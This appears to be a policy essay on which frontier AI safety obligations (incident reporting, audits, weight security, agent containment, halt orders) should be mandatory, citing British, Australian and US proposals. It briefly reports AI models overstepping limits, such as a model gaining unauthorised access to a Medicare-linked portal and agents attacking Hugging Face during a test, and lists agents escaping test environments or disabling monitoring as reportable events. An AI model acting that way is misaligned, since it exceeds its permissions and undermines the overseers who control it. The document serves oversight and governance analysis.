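Two British bodies reached different conclusions within six weeks of each other. One was the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to work with them to develop best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

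This approach depends on companies' cooperation. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that its access to unreleased ones has been under threat.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue that voluntary cooperation isn't enough. It doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety. The committee identifies ten gaps, including weak protection for whistleblowers and a lack of powers to inspect and halt models. It also suggests that Britain may need to place a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The two British approaches are compatible, because AISI could keep developing methods while Parliament gave a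 regulator the power to require them.

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, adds that companies would also have to publish safety frameworks and update their practices as standards change. The government expects to legislate in early 2027 but has not yet published a bill.

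In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which calls on governments to require developers to test their most capable models, engage outside evaluators and disclose risks and incidents. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would also give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous models. Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill for the US Congress, and the draft leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports that critics consider the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act and that Anthropic will revise it.

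The committee, the Australian government and Anthropic all want binding rules on incident reporting and outside evaluation. The tests support making both binding, but they also suggest splitting most obligations between levels.

| Obligation | Mandatory | Comply-or-explain, with a regulator as judge | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Report listed events by a deadline | Reporting format and extra detail | Share wider lessons with other developers |
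| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and announce changes in advance | Cover each standard subject | Set goals beyond the binding commitments |
| Third-party assessment | Give evaluators access and have compliance audited every year | Get an outside opinion on overall risk | Use several evaluators |
| Security of model weights | Keep out criminals and ordinary insiders | Use listed protections, and prepare for the most capable state hackers | Try new security techniques |
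| Models used inside the company | Contain and monitor agents | Use listed controls | Share containment methods |
| Risk thresholds | Set measurable thresholds | Adopt the regulator's reference levels | Publish numerical risk estimates |
| Evaluation methods | Disclose how the company counted results | Use common definitions where a result triggers a safeguard | Use particular tests |
| Stopping | Obey a halt order | Stop at a threshold if safeguards aren't ready | Pause earlier as a precaution |

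### Incident reporting

Incident reporting is the clearest case for a mandatory provision. Other developers and potential victims can't protect themselves against a failure they haven't heard about, and the company responsible has an obvious reason to keep quiet. A company can report that an agent broke into someone else's computer without any agreement on how to measure AI risk, and an unnecessary report wastes only some staff time.

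The law should list events that trigger a report whether or not anyone was hurt. These could include the theft of a model's weights, or an agent leaving its test environment, entering an outside system without permission or disabling its monitoring. SB 53 generally requires a report only after injury or death, and it probably didn't cover most of the more than 80 incidents in California's case against OpenAI. According to Xinhua, the Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Such a rule would cover a model's failed attempt to escape.

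Reporting deadlines should depend on the danger. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who finds an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the US Commerce Department. California already requires developers to report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

A reporting duty could disadvantage the companies that monitor most carefully. A developer with excellent monitoring may find 50 incidents while another with poor monitoring finds only five, so the careful one appears more dangerous. Companies might respond by monitoring less. To prevent this, regulators should set minimum standards for monitoring and penalise concealing an incident more heavily than the incident itself. Companies could report minor, contained events together in a regular log, so that urgent reports don't get lost among them.

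### Publishing and following a framework

Both publishing a framework and following it should be mandatory. Six of the 16 companies that promised a framework at Seoul weren't on METR's list more than nine months after the deadline, and none had to say why. Writing one is cheap for a large developer, and existing frameworks cover similar subjects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frameworks, and proposes regular reports on a developer's overall risk as well. These reports should be mandatory too, because a framework describes what a company plans to do, and a regulator also needs to know how much risk remains.

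The law can require each important safeguard to have an observable trigger, a definite action and a deadline, so that companies don't respond to a duty to follow their frameworks by making vaguer promises. Not every sentence should be enforceable, though, or companies will stop writing down ambitious plans. A framework could put goals in a separate section clearly labelled as non-binding.

Companies also need to be able to correct bad commitments. Under SB 53 they can publish a change up to 30 days after making it. A better rule would require notice before the change takes effect, except for changes that only add protection. If a company wanted to drop a safeguard, the regulator would then have time to object before the next release.

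### Third-party assessment

Outside assessors can check whether a company kept its promises, look for flaws in a model, or judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. They are far better at the first two tasks than at the third, so the law should treat the third differently from the first two.

A yearly audit of whether a company followed its framework should be mandatory. Such an audit requires little new science. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could have found the 11-month gap in its biological weapons filters by comparing the written policy with the records. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

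It should also be mandatory for developers to give outside evaluators access to models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Evaluators can therefore be useful before they know how to certify a model as safe. Developers should get an outside opinion on overall risk or explain why they haven't, but it is too early to make a favourable opinion a condition of every release.

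The main objection to making assessments compulsory is that the resulting certificates may be worthless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for a federal framework, warns that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Companies might then cite a clean audit as proof of safety.

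Anthropic's draft bill would make this problem worse. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves and would need no licence. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

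Licensing would help, especially if the regulator could also choose the evaluator. This takes public money. LawAI notes that the June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre in charge of the audit system. The regulator should also require audit reports to state what the auditor didn't examine, so that readers don't mistake a check of procedures for proof that a model is safe.

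### Security of model weights

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't get them back and the thief can remove the safeguards, so a basic level of security should be mandatory. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls conventional security practices foundational for frontier AI but adds that developers also need protections designed for its particular risks. Specialists agree much more about the conventional practices, so lawmakers can start with those.

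The law should name the attackers a company has to keep out, such as criminal groups and employees acting alone, and a regulator should maintain a list of protections. Companies could replace a listed protection if they showed that the substitute worked as well, as the EU code allows. Inspectors need to check the protections in private, because a public description of every defence would help attackers.

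It is harder to decide whether to require protection against the most capable state hackers, because perhaps no developer can provide it yet. If none can, a mandatory rule would either stop frontier development or, more likely, lead everyone to ignore it. But a recommendation would let companies put off expensive work indefinitely. A comply-or-explain rule fits better, because a company that falls short would have to give the regulator a plan with dates, and the regulator could limit what the company trains or stores until the plan was good enough.

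Hashim criticizes Anthropic's draft but considers its provisions on company security an improvement on the FRONTIER Act.

### Models used inside the company

The AI Security Institute says risks now emerge earlier, during AI development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered the attack. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use among the ten gaps it identifies.

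Containing and monitoring powerful agents should be mandatory as soon as a company starts running them. The company should also assess a new model before giving it to many staff or letting it work on the next model. Specific controls, such as how often a person has to review an agent's actions, should be comply-or-explain because the right controls depend on the task.

Researchers can reasonably fear that this would involve a regulator in every experiment. A large developer runs huge numbers of experiments, and some safety research requires deliberately giving a model dangerous abilities. Requiring permission for each test could slow down the work that makes models safer.

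Binding obligations should depend on what a model can access and do. A model on an isolated computer needs few controls even if it behaves badly. An agent needs many more if it has internet access, can run for days without supervision or can change the company's security settings. Inspectors could examine a sample of logs instead of approving experiments in advance. They would miss some violations, but the company would at least have to keep records that could show what happened.

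### Risk thresholds

Companies' frameworks have capability thresholds, while laws such as SB 53 have harm thresholds, which define how bad an event must be for the law to cover it. Anthropic's draft copied SB 53's figures for deaths, injuries and damage. Neither kind of threshold specifies what probability of a catastrophe is acceptable.

Developers should have to set measurable capability thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches one. An acceptable probability of harm is harder to make binding because estimates are still so unreliable. If one competent team put a model's annual risk at one in ten thousand and another put it at one in ten million, it would be hard to tell whether the model met a legal limit of one in a million a year.

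For now, a regulator should publish reference levels of risk, and a developer that wants to accept more risk should have to convince the regulator to allow it. The regulator could describe the levels in words at first and add numbers as measurement improves.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would probably find this too weak if it left companies with the final decision. It argues that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament. The committee is right in principle, since the public would bear most of the harm. Letting a regulator reject a company's reasons puts the decision in public hands without requiring a precise calculation of the risk, which no one can make.

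The harm threshold is a political choice and is easier to change. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it was probably time to reconsider California's figures (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

### Particular evaluation methods

Most evaluation methods should stay recommended. They change quickly, specialists disagree about them, and a compulsory test can become useless if developers train their models to pass it. AISI's voluntary approach suits evaluation well because its researchers can revise a method without asking Parliament.

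Companies should still have to disclose how they counted results. A regulator can't interpret a score without knowing, for example, whether refusals counted as successes.

If methods are only recommended, a company can try several and report the one that makes its model look safest. Common definitions should therefore be comply-or-explain where a test result decides whether a safeguard applies. A company could use a better test, but it would also have to report the result of the standard test or persuade the regulator that the standard test no longer worked.

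### Stopping development or release

The possible harm and the competitive pressure are greatest when a company may have to stop. Mistakes in that decision also have serious consequences, and there is little agreement on how to make it. A fixed rule for when to stop would be premature, but a company shouldn't be free to ignore an order to stop.

A developer's own commitments should be the first to become binding. If a model reaches a capability threshold and the promised safeguards aren't ready, the developer should stop until they are, unless the regulator accepts its reasons for continuing. Because this rule would apply to every developer in the country, a careful developer wouldn't fall behind domestic rivals that take less care.

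The government also needs the power to act on dangers that a framework didn't foresee. To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Hashim reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

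Imminence is a poor test for very large harms. Suppose a temporary halt costs $100 million. If the damage would be $1 billion, the halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of that damage by more than ten percentage points. If the damage would be $50 billion, the reduction need only exceed 0.2 points. A court that looks for an imminent disaster might refuse to order the halt in the second case, even though it would be just as justified.

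Cimino defended the draft by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. The risk of abuse is the best objection to a strong power, since an official could use that power to punish a company for its politics or to extract concessions on something else. Mowshowitz takes this risk seriously but argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and debate the decision afterwards, because some mistakes can't be undone.

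A short emergency order would address both concerns. The regulator could halt a release or a particular internal use for, say, 14 days, giving written reasons. The order would then expire unless a court extended it after weighing the harm on both sides. Without an extension, an unjustified order would delay the company by two weeks.

A regulator can't recall copies of a model whose weights anyone can download, so the developer should have to provide evidence of safety before releasing it. National law has limits too. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so Britain could restrict their use within its borders but couldn't stop their development.

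### Whether binding rules freeze immature methods

The British device law still rests on its original three guidelines, which shows that binding rules can be slow to change. An AI law that required today's best tests might similarly keep companies running them long after researchers had found better ones.

However, how hard a rule is to change matters more than how binding it is. Anthropic's draft would impose comparatively weak duties and make them hard to change. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override some state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argues that a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Cimino has since said that Anthropic will revise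 this part of the draft to clarify the states' role, including in setting standards for evaluators.

The order in which governments introduce duties also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint it reviewed looks like a list of obligations but is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Governments can require incident reports and access for evaluators first, because these produce the evidence needed to improve the tests. They should require judgements about overall safety later. If they waited for mature methods before introducing any duties, regulators would lack much of the information needed to develop those methods.

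### Whether minimums become ceilings

A company that meets a binding minimum can easily cite it when asked why it didn't do more, as the Korean ministry did after the Muan crash. If an AI law required one outside evaluation, developers that used to commission three could cut back to one and defend the cut by citing the law.

The evidence for this is mixed, since even Muan's safety area was more than twice the minimum. The median AI framework scored 18% in December 2025, when few frontier safety practices were legally binding. A company could have scored about three times that by copying its competitors' best practices. Most companies therefore did little even without a legal minimum to settle for.

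A rulebook should add a more demanding comply-or-explain provision above each mandatory minimum. The security rules proposed above do this by requiring companies to defend against criminals and to either plan for state hackers or justify the delay. A company that does only the minimum then has to defend that choice to someone who can reject it.

### Moving practices between levels

Every provision should have a review date, perhaps 18 months after it takes effect for evaluation methods and three years for more settled practices. By that date, the regulator would have to keep, change or remove the provision and publish its reasons. Mandatory safeguards should stay in force if the regulator misses the date, since otherwise companies could remove them by delaying the review.

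Reviews need data on whether companies follow recommended practices. Only two of 38 large German companies reported on their code's suggestions, so it is unclear whether the other 36 followed them. AI developers should have to tell the regulator whether they follow each recommended practice, but not why. This duty should continue for a few years after a practice moves to a lower tier, so that the regulator can see whether companies abandon it.

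Some recommended practices should become comply-or-explain automatically. This could happen once two large developers had used a practice for a year and an outside assessor had confirmed that it worked, unless the regulator published a reason not to make the change. Hong Kong's stock exchange made internal audit comply-or-explain after 51% of companies had disclosed having it, but a majority rule would work badly among a handful of AI developers, because each could hold back to avoid triggering the duty. If only two developers were needed, the rest couldn't block the change by refusing to adopt the practice.

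A comply-or-explain provision could become mandatory at its next review if companies kept departing from it for reasons that the regulator rejected. If the regulator accepted most of their reasons, the provision probably needs rewriting. A serious incident should also bring forward the review of any provision that might have prevented it, but it shouldn't automatically make the provision mandatory, since the incident may have had another cause. Germany made audit committees compulsory only after the Wirecard fraud, and an early review would at least speed up such a response.

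The regulator should have a deadline for rejecting explanations, and there should be a rule for what happens if it doesn't answer in time. Treating silence as refusal could let a staff shortage block harmless releases, while treating it as approval could let companies get weak explanations through by sending them when the regulator is busy. The better default depends on whether the company's decision can be reversed. Silence could count as temporary approval for a change to an evaluation method, but a developer that wants to publish a model's weights should have to wait for an answer.
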